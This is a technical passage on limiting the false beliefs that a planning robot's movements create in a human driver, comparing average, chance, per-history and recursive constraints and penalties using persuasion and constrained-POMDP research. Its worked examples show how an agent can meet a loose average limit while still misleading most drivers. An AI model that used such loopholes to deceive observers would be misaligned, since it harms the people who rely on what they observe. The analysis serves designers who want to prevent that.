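The planning problem stated at the start of the report uses the per-history form. Any plan that satisfies it also satisfies the other two.

### The two bays under each limit

The robot's three plans have peak beliefs of 0.692 for right-right, 0.6 for right-left and 0.5, the driver's starting belief, for left-left. If the designer limits the average peak to 0.65, the robot's best policy is to choose at random between two plans before it sets off, turning right twice in 78% of runs and left twice in the other 22%. The average peak is $0.78 \times 0.692 + 0.22 \times 0.5 = 0.65$ and the average reward is $0.78 \times 10 + 0.22 \times 7 = 9.34$. This policy meets the average limit exactly, but the driver's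 belief still rises above 0.65 in 78% of runs.

The robot mixes in left-left, its least rewarding plan, because left-left lowers the peak the most for the reward lost. These runs inform a few drivers very well so that the robot can mislead the rest. Replacing a right-right run with a left-left run loses 3 units of reward and lowers the peak by 0.192, a loss of 15.6 units per unit of probability. Replacing it with right-left loses only 2 units but lowers the peak by just 0.092, a loss of 21.7 units per unit of probability.

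| Limit | Best policy | Average reward | Runs that pass 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | right-right always | 10 | 100% |
| Average belief at each step at most 0.65 | right-right 89%, left-left 11% | 9.67 | 89% |
| Average peak at most 0.65 | right-right 78%, left-left 22% | 9.34 | 78% |
| Chance limit, $\alpha = 0.1$ | right-right 10%, right-left 90% | 8.2 | 10% |
| Per-history | right-left always | 8 | 0% |

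A limit on the average belief at each step is looser than a limit on the average peak belief, because a left-left run then counts with its final belief of 0.308 and offsets other runs even more. Averaging surprisal instead of probability helps only a little. With the matching limit of 1.050 on average peak surprisal, the share of right-right runs falls from 78% to 73%.

A designer could also try to fix the average limit by tightening it. To get right-right down to 10% of runs, the average peak has to stay below 0.519. The robot's best policy is then right-right in 10% of runs and left-left in the rest, for a reward of 7.3. That is less than the 8.2 it earns under the chance limit, which misleads the same share of drivers, and less than the 8 it earns under the per-history limit, which misleads nobody past the cap.

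Forbidding the robot to randomise does not solve the problem either, because a robot that can see a clock could choose its route by the seconds reading, a deterministic rule with the same effect as randomising. A robot that had to follow the same plan every time would choose right-left, since only right-left and left-left, of the three fixed plans, have a peak under 0.65.

I would use an average limit only where the harm is roughly proportional to the belief and one person's accurate belief makes up for another's error. That may be true for an advertiser estimating the habits of a large population, but it isn't for a driver choosing a lane. A chance limit restricts how often drivers are misled but not how badly, so in the permitted 10% of runs the driver's false belief could reach 0.99. A second limit can prevent this, for example by requiring that the belief never pass 0.9 in any history.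 The designer should also define what counts as one run. If the same driver meets the robot on 20 days, and each day has an independent 10% chance of a breach, the chance of at least one breach is 88%.

### Ex ante and ex post limits in persuasion

Economists have studied the gap between average and per-history limits in models of Bayesian persuasion. In these models, a sender commits to a rule for sending signals, then learns the state of the world and sends a signal according to the rule. The receiver knows the rule, updates by Bayes' theorem and acts. Babichenko and colleagues consider limits on the posteriors that the sender may cause. For a continuous function $f$ of the posterior $p$ and a constant $c$, an ex ante constraint, which corresponds to an average limit, requires $\mathbb{E}(f(p)) \le c$. An ex post constraint, which corresponds to a per-history limit, requires $f(p) \le c$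 for every posterior that the rule can produce.

An ex post constraint is formally a special case of an ex ante one, because a designer can replace $f$ with $\max(f, c)$, whose average can stay at $c$ only if $f$ never exceeds $c$. In the two-bay example, the designer would count every peak below 0.65 as 0.65, so a well-informed driver could no longer offset a misled one.

Their Example 5.1 shows how much a sender can gain from the looser, ex ante constraint. The state is 0 or 1, each with probability 1/2. The limit applies to the receiver's probability for state 1, with $c = 1/2 + \varepsilon$. If $p$ is the receiver's posterior for state 1, the sender gets nothing when $p$ is 1/2 or less, and $2p - 1$ when it is higher. Under that constraint, the sender can reveal the state. The posterior is then 1 or 0 with equal probability, so its average is 1/2 and the sender's expected utility is 1/2.

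Under the ex post constraint, the sender can do no better than to produce posteriors of 0 and $c$. The posteriors have to average 1/2, so the signal that leads to $c$ has probability $1/(2c) = 1/(1 + 2\varepsilon)$. It earns the sender $2c - 1 = 2\varepsilon$, and the expected utility is

$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{1+2\varepsilon}$$

At a cap of 0.65 this is 0.231, so the looser constraint is worth 2.2 times as much to the sender. At a cap of 0.51 it is 0.0196, and the ratio is 25.5. The ratio grows without bound as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero.

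In this example, the ex ante constraint, which limits the average posterior to 0.65, excludes no rule. If a receiver knows the sender's rule, their posteriors always average to the prior, which is 0.5 here. The constraint excluded something in the two-bay example only because the driver is wrong about how the robot behaves.

Babichenko and colleagues also give a condition under which the ratio stays bounded. Suppose there is a number $M \ge 1$ (unrelated to the peak belief above) such that, for any two posteriors $p_1$ and $p_2$ and any weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1,

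$$\lambda\, u(p_1) + (1-\lambda)\, u(p_2) \le M\, u(\lambda p_1 + (1-\lambda) p_2)$$

Under this condition, merging two posteriors into their weighted average divides the sender's expected utility by at most $M$. If there are $m$ constraints and each $f$ is convex, the best ex post rule gives the sender at least $1/M^m$ of the utility from the best ex ante rule. The proof merges a posterior that breaks the limit with one strictly within it, so that the result is exactly at the limit, and repeats this until no posterior breaks the limit. The factor is exact for a single constraint. In a standard second-price auction, where the sender is an auctioneer with information about the item, the condition holds with $M = 2$, both for the auctioneer's revenue and for the winner's value. In Example 5.1 no $M$ works, because the sender's utility is zero over a range of posteriors. Merging the posteriors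 0 and 1 at equal weights reduces the average utility from 1/2 to zero.

A planning agent can't usually count on this bound. A sender can choose its signals freely and can always merge two of them by sending the same signal in both cases. But a robot's signals are its movements, and there may be no route that leaves the driver with the intermediate belief. The robot's reward depends on the route as well as on what the driver thinks.

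### Limits that depend on what is true

Like Wu and Lin's privacy condition, Babichenko and colleagues' constraints depend only on the posterior, whereas a limit on belief in false propositions also depends on the actual state.

The difference changes the result of Example 5.1. If the cap of 0.65 applies to the probability the receiver gives to whichever state is false, the sender may reveal the state, since that probability is then zero. The sender again earns 1/2. If the cap applies to the posterior for state 1, the sender has to stay vague. When the state is 0, the best ex post rule still sends the signal for state 1 with probability 0.54, and the receiver then gives the false state a probability of 0.65. Compared with the cap on false beliefs, the cap on the posterior reduces the sender's utility by more than half and gives the receiver worse information.

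A truth-dependent cap also changes the shape of the set of permitted posteriors. If the sender uses a signal in both states, the receiver's posterior for state 1 must be at most 0.65 when the state is 0 and at least 0.35 when it is 1. If the sender uses a signal in only one state, the receiver becomes certain of the truth. The permitted posteriors are therefore 0, 1 and everything from 0.35 to 0.65. Because this set has gaps, merging two permitted signals can break the cap. For example, merging posteriors of 1 and 0.5 at equal weights gives 0.75, which exceeds the cap although both original posteriors satisfy it. The bound of $M^m$ requires convex constraints, so it does not carry over from posterior limits to limits on false belief.

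### A rover that accepts the cost it was told to avoid

Average limits cause another difficulty when the agent learns something as it acts. The solution to a constrained POMDP is the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected total cost, calculated at the start, stays within a budget. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this difficulty with a rover in a cave.

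The rover can take tunnel A or tunnel B, and A has the higher expected reward. Driving over rocks damages the wheels, at a cost of 10. The expected cost may be at most 5. The rover knows that B has no rocks and believes that A has them with probability 0.5. Before entering a tunnel, it observes the terrain in A, and this observation is correct with probability 0.8.

Suppose the observation is bad news. The rover now believes that A is rocky with probability 0.8, so the expected cost of A is 8. The optimal policy still takes A, even though tunnel B is available and within the budget. After good news the expected cost of A is only 2, and both kinds of news are equally likely, so the expected cost at the start is $0.5 \times 8 + 0.5 \times 2 = 5$. The policy meets its budget because the budget limits only this initial average, in which the low cost after good news offsets the high cost after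 bad news. Ho and colleagues call this behaviour stochastic self-destruction.

It also makes the rover inconsistent. If it stops after the bad news and plans again with the same budget of 5, it now plans to take B, which contradicts the first plan. In a simplified version of the problem, the original policy has an expected reward of 12, and heading for B from the beginning has 10. A rover that starts on the original policy and then replans earns less than either. In the experiments, a solver for ordinary constrained POMDPs earned 12.00 but overran its budget in 51% of runs. A version that replanned at every step never overran its budget but earned only 6.12.

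The robot in the two-bay example has the same problem. Suppose it adopts the average limit of 0.65, draws lots, and gets the plan of turning right twice. After the first right turn, the driver's belief is 0.6, and a certain second right turn would bring it to a peak of 0.692, above the limit. If the robot now replans with the same limit, its best policy is to turn right with probability 0.54 and left otherwise. Over both stages, it earns 8.63 on average. It could have earned 9.08 by mixing right-right with right-left from the start, but it rejected that option because its original policy had a higher expected value, 9.34.

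### The recursive limit

Ho and colleagues' remedy is to apply the budget after every history as well as at the start. Let $W(h_t)$ be the expected cost already incurred along history $h_t$, and let $V_C^\pi(b_t)$ be the expected cost still to come under policy $\pi$, where $b_t$ now stands for the agent's own belief. For a budget $\hat c$, a recursively constrained POMDP requires

$$W(h_t) + \gamma^t\, V_C^\pi(b_t) \le \hat c \quad \text{for every } h_t \text{ that } \pi \text{ can produce}$$

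The same condition can be written with a remaining budget $d$. It starts at $d(h_0) = \hat c$, and each action reduces it:

$$d(h_{t+1}) = \frac{d(h_t) - C(b_t, a_t)}{\gamma}$$

The policy must keep $V_C^\pi(b_t) \le d(h_t)$ at all times. After bad news in the cave, the rover has incurred no cost and its remaining limit is 5. A has an expected cost of 8, which exceeds that limit, so the rover takes B. After good news, A has an expected cost of 2 and is allowed.

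An ordinary constrained POMDP may need a randomised policy, but here a deterministic one is always enough, provided that at least one policy meets the limit. Suppose an optimal policy randomises between two actions after some history. It is a mixture of two policies, each of which always takes a different one of the actions there. If the limit applied only at the start, one of these policies could exceed it as long as the other stayed far enough below it. The recursive limit must also hold separately for the histories that follow each action, so one action cannot compensate for the other. Both policies therefore meet the limit on their own, and the agent gets at least as much reward by always choosing the better one. Repeating this step at every history removes all the randomness.

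Bellman's principle says that the remainder of an optimal plan is itself optimal for the situation the agent has reached. It fails in the ordinary constrained POMDP because the right choice after bad news depends on how much the rover would have spent after good news, which is not part of its present situation. The principle holds again under the recursive limit because the pair $(b_t, d(h_t))$ contains everything about the past needed to apply the limit, so replanning agrees with the original plan. Ho and colleagues prove that a Bellman update preserves an optimal policy's rewards and compliance, and that repeated updates converge to the optimal reward from a suitable starting point.

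The stricter limit reduces reward more on some problems than on others. On the simplified cave problem, their solver earned 10.00 with no overruns. On one version of a rock-sampling problem, it earned 11.77 with no overruns, while an ordinary solver earned 11.98 but overran its budget in 41% of runs. The gap was wider on a constrained version of the tiger problem, in which an agent listens at two doors before opening one. Their solver earned −5.75 there, while the ordinary solver earned −1.69 but overran in 75% of runs. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Gan and Mandal, 2026) also limits the expected remaining cost after every reachable history.

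Ho and colleagues present their limit as a compromise, because they consider a limit on the worst outcome too conservative for an agent that cannot see the true state. In the cave, for example, there is a 0.2 chance of rocks in A, with a cost of 10, even after good news, so a worst-case budget of 5 would forbid A.

Their objection has less force for a cap on an observer's belief. Suppose the agent incurs a cost of 1 when the driver's belief first passes 0.65, with a budget of 0.1 and no discounting. If the budget applies only at the start, this is the 10% chance limit. Under the recursive limit, any history that contains a breach has already incurred a cost of 1, which is over the budget, so the policy may not produce it, and the recursive limit becomes a per-history limit. This is because the robot can calculate the driver's posterior exactly and always knows whether a breach has occurred,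 whereas the rover can only estimate whether the tunnel has rocks. The argument about mixtures applies here too, and under a per-history cap the robot never needs to randomize.

### Chance limits on beliefs

The worst-case objection applies again when the agent is unsure what is true. Suppose the robot's sensors give a 0.8 chance that the parcel is at A and a 0.2 chance that it is at B. Turning left twice would leave the driver with a probability of 0.692 for A, which breaks the cap if the parcel is really at B. A per-history limit that covers every state the robot considers possible would forbid left-left until the robot had ruled out B completely, so the robot could hardly tell the driver anything. An average limit can be too loose. Under right-right, the average probability for the wrong bay never rises above 0.615, so a limit of 0.65 on the average at each step would let the robot lead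 the driver toward the bay it thinks less likely. A chance limit of 0.2 sensibly allows left-left, which has a 0.2 chance of a breach, and forbids right-right, which has a 0.8 chance.

Zhitnikov and Indelman (2023), in *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning*, define a chance limit on a sequence of beliefs. It has two parameters. One, $\delta$, is the standard that each belief must meet, and the other, $\varepsilon$, is the probability with which the future may fail it:

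$$P\big(\phi(b_\ell) \ge \delta \text{ for every step } \ell \text{ up to the horizon}\big) \ge 1 - \varepsilon$$

Here $\phi$ can be any function of the belief. In their main application, it is the probability that a robot is clear of obstacles, and the belief is the robot's own. The definition applies to an observer if $\phi = 1 - b(F)$ and $\delta = 1 - c$, so a cap of 0.65 gives $\delta = 0.35$. Setting $\varepsilon = 0.1$ then gives the chance limit under which the robot earned a reward of 8.2, and setting $\varepsilon = 0$ gives the per-history limit.

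Zhitnikov and Indelman's limit differs from the usual chance constraint in robotics, which bounds the overall probability of a collision, averaged over everything the robot might observe. For example, a robot might receive one of two equally likely observations, after which the risk of collision will be 0.01 or 0.19. The overall risk is 0.1, so the plan satisfies a constraint of 0.1 applied at the start. Their limit applies to each future belief separately. With $\delta = 0.9$, the belief with a risk of 0.19 fails, so the plan is acceptable only if $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.5. Zhitnikov and Indelman criticize the usual constraint much as Ho and colleagues criticize the average budget, but they note that earlier work partly addressed the problem by applying the constraint again at later beliefs.

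They also define a cumulative form, in which the sum of $\phi$ over the steps must reach $\delta$, for questions such as when a robot has explored enough. As a limit on false belief, it would have the weakness of any time average, so the form that applies at every step is safer. Setting $\varepsilon = 0$ does not give complete certainty in practice, because their planner checks a finite sample of possible futures and can miss a breach outside it.

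### What a correctly informed observer gets for free

Some protection comes from Bayes' rule alone, without any limit on the agent. Suppose the truth is A and the observer is right about how an agent with goal A behaves. Write $O_t = b_t(B)/b_t(A)$ for the observer's odds on the falsehood. New evidence $e$ multiplies these odds by $P(e \mid B)/P(e \mid A)$, and since A is true, $e$ occurs with probability $P(e \mid A)$. The expected new odds are

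$$\mathbb{E}_A(O_{t+1} \mid h_t) = \sum_e P(e \mid A)\, \frac{P(e \mid B)}{P(e \mid A)}\, O_t = O_t \sum_e P(e \mid B) = O_t$$

provided that all the evidence possible under B is also possible under A. If some of it is not, the expected odds fall.

A martingale is a process whose expected next value equals its present value. The likelihood ratio is a familiar example in statistics. *Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values* (2009) describes it and its connection to posterior odds. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, interpret it as the wealth of a gambler who bets against the true hypothesis at fair prices, and who may get lucky but cannot expect to make money.

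Ville's inequality (1939) says that a nonnegative martingale has a probability of at most $1/k$ of ever reaching $k$ times its starting value. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) illustrates the case $k = 2$ with a series of fair bets, where the chance of ever doubling your money is at most one half. Lindon and Malek (2020), in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data*, apply the inequality to posterior odds. If the odds start even, the probability that the odds against a true hypothesis ever reach $1/u$ is at most $u$. They use this to let companies monitor an experiment continuously without raising the rate of false alarms.

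For an observer it means that

$$P_A\big(b_t(B) \ge c \text{ at some } t\big) \le \frac{b_0(B)}{1 - b_0(B)} \cdot \frac{1-c}{c}$$

A rise from 0.5 to 0.95 takes the odds from 1 to 19, so its probability is at most 1/19, or about 5%. The 99% threshold that Chandra and colleagues set for their chatbot users corresponds to odds of 99. If the chatbot's messages really had the probabilities that the users assumed, at most one user in 99 would ever cross it. The bound covers the whole interaction, so an agent can't exceed it by stopping when the observer is most wrong. It also holds with several false types, because the sum of their odds against the truth is also a martingale.

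The driver's case shows how close the bound can be. If a robot bound for A really turned right 40% of the time, each turn would multiply the odds on B by 1.5 with probability 0.4 and by 2/3 with probability 0.6, for an average of 1. Ville's inequality then gives a probability of at most $1/2.25 = 0.444$ that the odds ever reach 2.25, their value after two right turns. With only two junctions, the actual probability is 0.16. On an endless route, it is $(0.4/0.6)^2 = 0.444$, the same as the bound.

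This automatic protection works well against extreme errors but not moderate ones. For a driver whose belief starts at 0.5, the bound on the probability of ever passing 0.65 is 0.538, which is too high to be much use. A designer who wants a 10% limit on the chance of passing the cap, using this protection alone, would have to raise the cap to 0.91.

Hart and Rinott (2022) show in *Posterior Probabilities* that the observer's expected posterior on the truth, calculated under the truth, is also never below the prior. They argue that, by Bayes' rule, a signal that moves the observer's probability for the truth from $p$ to $q$ is $q/p$ times as likely under the truth as the observer expected. High posteriors are therefore more common than the observer expected, and low ones rarer. The observer expected an average of exactly $p$, so the actual average is at least $p$. For a driver with a correct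 model, the expected probability for A rises from 0.5 to 0.52 after one turn and 0.538 after two.

This second guarantee covers the true type but not every true statement. Hart and Rinott give an example with three equally likely states, α, β and γ, in which a signal appears with probability 3/8, 3/4 and 1/2 respectively. Suppose the state is γ. The observer's belief in the true statement "it is β or γ" starts at 0.667. It moves to 0.769 if the signal appears and 0.545 if it doesn't, for an average of 0.657. Belief in a true statement therefore falls on average, and belief in the false statement "it is α" rises. In a second paper with the same main title, Hart and Rinott (2022) show that with two hypotheses the probability of the false one always falls on average, but with more than two its expected probability can rise and fall many times before it vanishes. Even honest evidence can therefore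 push belief in a listed falsehood toward its cap, although Ville's bound on the falsehood's odds against the truth still holds.

The limit depends on the observer having the right probabilities for the agent's behaviour. The robot in the two-bay example escapes the limit because the driver's probabilities are wrong. The driver expects a robot bound for A to turn right 40% of the time at each junction, but because of the roadworks, this one turns right every time. The odds on B therefore grow by half at each junction, and two right turns in a row, to which the driver gave a probability of 0.16 for such a robot, happen on every run. On a longer route with eight right turns, the driver would reach 0.96 for B every time, whereas a correctly informed driver would do so at most about 4% of the time.

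Smaller mismatches weaken the protection gradually. If the robot turned right half the time instead of 40%, the expected odds on B would grow by a factor of $0.5 \times 1.5 + 0.5 \times 2/3 = 1.083$ at each junction. The bound on the chance of a $k$-fold rise within $n$ junctions would become $1.083^n/k$. Over twenty junctions, the bound on the chance that the probability of B rises from 0.5 to 0.95 would increase from 5% to 26%.

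Correcting the driver's model restores the protection. A driver who knew about the roadworks would expect a robot bound for A to turn right at both junctions, and would still give each right turn a probability of 0.6 for a robot bound for B. Two right turns would then lower the driver's probability for B from 0.5 to 0.265, and the robot could take its shortest route without breaking the cap.

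## Penalty or hard limit

A designer can give a planner the cap in two forms. The formula at the start of the report uses a hard limit. With a penalty, the planner rules out no plan but subtracts a charge for false belief from the reward. If $R$ is the total reward of a run and $M$ is again the peak belief in the false propositions, the two problems are

$$\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\pi(R) \;\text{ subject to } M \le c \text{ in every history} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\pi(R - wM)$$

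The weight $w$ sets how much reward the agent must gain to justify raising the observer's false belief by a given amount.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) say in *Position* that penalties are popular in deep learning because a penalized objective fits easily into standard training code. They argue that a fixed penalty is often the wrong default for a requirement that must be met. In the two-bay example, no penalty weight makes the robot choose the plan it chooses under the cap.

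### A price on the driver's belief

The table shows each plan's reward minus $w$ times its peak belief.

| Weight | Right-right | Right-left | Left-left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.54 | 5.00 | 4.50 |
| 12 | 1.69 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 15.6 | −0.80 | −1.36 | −0.80 |
| 25 | −7.31 | −7.00 | −5.50 |

Right-right scores highest at every weight below 15.6, and left-left at every weight above it. Right-left never scores highest, because it beats right-right only when $w$ is above 21.7 and left-left only when $w$ is below 10. If a designer raises the weight until the robot stops turning right twice, the robot switches to left-left and gives up 3 units of reward, although right-left would satisfy the cap and give up only 2.

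A graph with peak belief on the horizontal axis and reward on the vertical shows why. Left-left is at (0.5, 7), right-left at (0.6, 8) and right-right at (0.692, 10). Maximizing $R - wM$ amounts to lowering a straight line of slope $w$ from above until it touches a point. Such a line can touch only the upper hull, the shape of a string pulled tight over the top of the points. Here the string runs straight from left-left to right-right. At 0.6 its height is 8.56, which is 0.56 above right-left. If right-left had earned 9, it would have been on the hull and maximized $R - wM$ at every weight from 10.8 to 20.

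Measuring belief on another scale does not necessarily help. Right-left earns only 8, and the string passes above it at 8.38 if the horizontal axis shows surprisal and at 8.5 if it shows log-odds.

Ramirez and colleagues give a smooth example of the same failure. The task is to minimize $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ below some level between 0 and 1. The solution is the point where $\sin x$ equals that level. Every penalty weight below 1 gives $x = \pi/2$, which violates the limit, and every weight above 1 gives $x = 0$, which satisfies the limit but makes $\cos x$ as large as possible. They add that a designer can't easily check for this problem in advance, because the check requires knowing the trade-off curve near the limit, and finding that part of the curve means solving the constrained problem.

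### The Lagrangian and the duality gap

The Lagrangian connects the two formulations by charging only for the difference between the peak and the cap:

$$L(\pi, w) = \mathbb{E}_\pi(R) - w\,\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi(M) - c\big)$$

For a fixed $w$, the extra term $wc$ is the same for every plan, so the plan that maximizes $L$ also solves the penalty problem. In this setting $w$ is called a Lagrange multiplier.

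The Lagrangian also gives an upper bound on what a compliant plan can earn. If a plan's average peak is within the cap, the quantity in brackets is zero or negative, so $L$ is at least as large as the plan's reward. The maximum of $L$ over all plans is therefore at least the reward of the best compliant plan, whatever $w$ is. The dual problem is to find the weight that makes this bound as low as possible. In the two-bay example, that weight is 15.6 and the bound is

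$$10 - 15.6 \times (0.692 - 0.65) = 7 + 15.6 \times (0.65 - 0.5) = 9.34$$

The best compliant fixed plan earns 8. The difference of 1.34 is the duality gap.

Randomizing closes the gap, because a mixture of left-left and right-right can reach any point on the straight part of the hull. But the mixture that earns 9.34, described in the previous section, breaks the cap in 78% of runs, so it solves the problem with an average limit but not the one with a per-history cap.

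Under mild conditions, randomizing generally closes the gap in standard constrained MDPs. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) shows that a gap can remain when the agent is unsure of the transition probabilities and the limit must hold for the worst of them. In continuous spaces, the gap can close without randomizing. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) proves this for problems in which no single state has positive probability. A deterministic policy can then mix plans by using fine details of the state, as the robot could with its clock.

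### Why the right weight does not give the right policy

A designer cannot determine the optimal policy from the optimal multiplier alone. At $w = 15.6$, right-right, left-left and every mixture of them have the same penalized reward, so maximizing that reward does not single out the mixture that meets the limit.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes a monitoring task in which no choice of reward weights singles out the right behavior, even though the duality gap is zero. An agent moves among three regions. It must spend at least a third of its time in each of two of them and otherwise as much time as possible in the third, which it has to leave after every visit. Choosing between the available moves with equal probability is optimal. Suppose the designer gives time in the third region a weight of 1 and chooses a weight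 for each of the other two. If both chosen weights are below 1, the agent avoids those two regions as far as it can. If the larger is above 1, the agent stays in that region forever. If both equal 1, all policies are equally good.

Many algorithms adjust the weight after each run instead of fixing it in advance:

$$w \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; w + \eta\,(M - c)\big)$$

Here $\eta$ is a step size. With $\eta = 10$, each right-right run raises the robot's weight by 0.42 and each left-left run lowers it by 1.5. Starting from zero, the robot turns right twice in each of the first 37 runs, which brings the weight just past 15.6. It then turns left twice in one run, returns to right-right for four runs, turns left twice again, and so on. It never chooses right-left, because that plan is not the best at any weight.

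Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that an agent that keeps updating its weights in this way meets its long-run average limits with probability one and earns close to the best possible reward. They treat the multiplier as part of the agent's state, where it records how far the agent has fallen behind its requirements. But the designer cannot stop the updates and keep the latest policy, because each policy along the way is one of the extremes. Meeting limits only on average suits monitoring, where extra time in a region today makes up for too little yesterday. For the robot, it means that 37 drivers are misled before the driver on run 38 is very well informed.

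Whether the policy settles also depends on how fast it and the multiplier change. In Szepesvári's simulations in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), the policy kept swinging between its extremes when the multiplier changed slowly and the policy quickly. When he reversed the speeds, the policy settled on the optimal mixture. For the robot, that would still be a mixture of right-right and left-left.

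Damping the updates can do better. Ramirez and colleagues recovered the correct solution of the $\cos x$ problem at every level they tested by using a form of damping equivalent to the augmented Lagrangian method, which adds a penalty on the square of any excess over the limit. For a robot restricted to fixed plans, the added penalty selects right-left if its coefficient is large enough. If the multiplier starts at zero, half the coefficient times $0.042^2$ must exceed 2, so the coefficient must be above about 2,240.

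### Limits that no reward can express

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that maximizing the expected sum of a single reward can capture everything we mean by goals. Constrained MDPs are a counterexample to a strong reading of it. Szepesvári, drawing on Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, explains that every ordinary MDP has a deterministic optimal policy, whereas a constrained MDP may have only randomized optimal policies. In that case, no single reward on the same states and actions can replace the constraint. In *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) reach the same conclusion for a wider class of problems and for rewards that depend only on the state and action.

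A deeper reason is that an average limit of 0.65 violates the independence axiom of decision theory. Under this axiom, if you prefer one option to another, you should still prefer it after mixing each of them, in the same proportion, with the same third option. The robot must prefer right-left to right-right, because right-right is over the limit. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the robot carries out its chosen plan or turns left twice. Right-right then has an average peak of 0.596 and an average reward of 8.5, and right-left has 0.55 and 7.5. Both are within the limit, so the robot now prefers right-right because it has the higher reward. Maximizing an expected reward can never produce such a reversal, as *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) points out in its discussion of an animal that gathers food within a risk budget.

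These results apply to average limits and to chance limits that permit some breaches, but not to a per-history cap on a posterior that the agent can compute. With such a cap, the agent can keep the driver's posterior in its state and remove every action that breaks the cap or makes a breach unavoidable. This leaves an ordinary MDP with a deterministic optimal policy. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) makes this argument for physical failures, such as a satellite crashing, and uses it to show when a penalty is enough.

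### Charging for the breach instead of the level

Suppose the robot incurs a fixed penalty $p$ if the driver's belief ever passes 0.65. Right-right then scores $10 - p$, and the other plans keep their scores of 8 and 7. Right-left wins for every $p$ above 2, so the designer needs only a lower bound on $p$, not an exact value. Ramirez and colleagues exempt this kind of penalty from their criticism.

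The lower bound depends on what the agent could gain from a breach. A designer who knew only that no route earns more than 10, and that some compliant route earns at least 7, could safely choose any charge above 3. Massiani and colleagues prove that a finite threshold exists for deterministic systems in which failure comes within $T$ steps of becoming unavoidable. In discrete time, any penalty above the following value is enough:

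$$p^* = \frac{1}{\gamma^{T}}\left(R_U\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T+1}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{R_{\text{out}} - R_{\text{in}}}{\gamma} - V_{\min}\right)$$

$R_U$ is the highest reward per step once failure is unavoidable, $R_{\text{out}}$ is the highest reward for an action that leaves the safe states, $R_{\text{in}}$ is the lowest reward for an action that stays in them, and $V_{\min}$ is the lowest value of any safe state. The worst safe option has to be better than the best unsafe one.

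The threshold depends on how the designer writes the reward. In the satellite example, a penalty of 1 worked when the reward was 1 at the target position and zero elsewhere. When the reward was for being near the target at any speed, the penalty had to be 111. When the reward instead subtracted points for high speeds and for using the thruster, the penalty had to be at least 136.

Delay also raises the threshold, because the penalty is discounted by $\gamma^T$. If the robot discounts at 0.9 per step and the penalty comes twenty steps after the second right turn, it must exceed $2/0.9^{20}$, or about 16.5, to outweigh a gain of 2. The designer should therefore penalize the robot as soon as the modelled belief passes the cap, rather than wait for the driver to make a mistake. This requires a state that shows when a breach has happened. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through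 State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) takes this approach for general costs, adding the cost so far to the state and penalizing the agent when the total exceeds the limit. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) contrasts an infinite penalty after a breach, which aims to prevent every breach, with its own bounded penalty, which makes it possible to prove how far a learning agent can fall short.

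A penalty on breaches does not work when the limit is on the probability of a breach. Suppose the designer permits breaches in up to 10% of runs. A penalty below 2 leads to a breach in every run, and a penalty above 2 leads to none. At exactly 2, right-right and right-left score equally, and the robot may mix them in any proportion, so the penalty does not keep breaches within 10%. Massiani and colleagues conclude that penalties alone are ill-suited to problems that allow some risk.

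A penalty also does not give complete protection when the agent chooses partly at random. Some learning methods reward an agent for keeping its choices varied, and *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) shows that a large penalty can then make the probability of failure as small as the designer likes, but not zero. Suppose the robot chooses each of its three plans with probability proportional to the exponential of the plan's score. With a penalty of 2, it still chooses right-right in 42% of runs, and getting that below 1% requires a penalty of about 6.3.

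### The case for a penalty on belief

If a false belief does harm in proportion to its strength, and the designer knows the rate, then a penalty on the level of false belief is correct. At 12 units of harm per unit of probability, the benefit of turning right twice outweighs the harm to the driver. At 20, the robot should turn left twice. Right-left is never the best plan under this assumption, so it is not a defect that the robot never chooses it. The objection to a linear penalty holds only if the cap has some special significance, for example if the driver acts at that level of confidence.

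The exact threshold is often arbitrary. Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty may be more natural for a proxy with no clear threshold, and the modelled posterior is a proxy for what the driver really thinks. Suppose right-right produced a peak of 0.651, just over a limit of 0.65. A robot with a hard limit would give up 2 units of reward to lower the peak, although no driver would behave differently at 0.649. A penalty with a weight of 12 would subtract only 0.012 units for the excess of 0.001. This works because the penalty depends on the size of the excess. A fixed penalty for any breach would jump at the threshold, as a hard limit does.

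Penalties are also easier to work with. Any solver for ordinary MDPs can handle them, while constrained solvers may oscillate or need damping. A penalized problem always has a solution, even if the driver's belief starts above the cap.

### The case for a hard limit

With a penalty, a large enough reward can always outweigh the penalty for creating a false belief. If the operator doubled the robot's rewards to 20, 16 and 14, the penalty weight at which it stops misleading the driver would also double, from 15.6 to 31.2. A robot with a weight of 20 would then switch from left-left to right-right, although nothing about the driver had changed. Under the hard limit, the robot would still choose right-left. A penalty for breaching the limit has the same weakness as a penalty on false beliefs, since a bonus for fast delivery could exceed it.

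A designer also can't tell from a penalty weight what belief will result. Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average between about 50% and 54%, the six largest raised it to 75% or more, and none came within a percentage point of the target. When they instead adjusted the multiplier during training, using the same 20 values as step sizes, 15 of the values reached the target, with 84% accuracy, compared with 74% for the closest penalty weight. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable weight, but each attempt requires a full training run.

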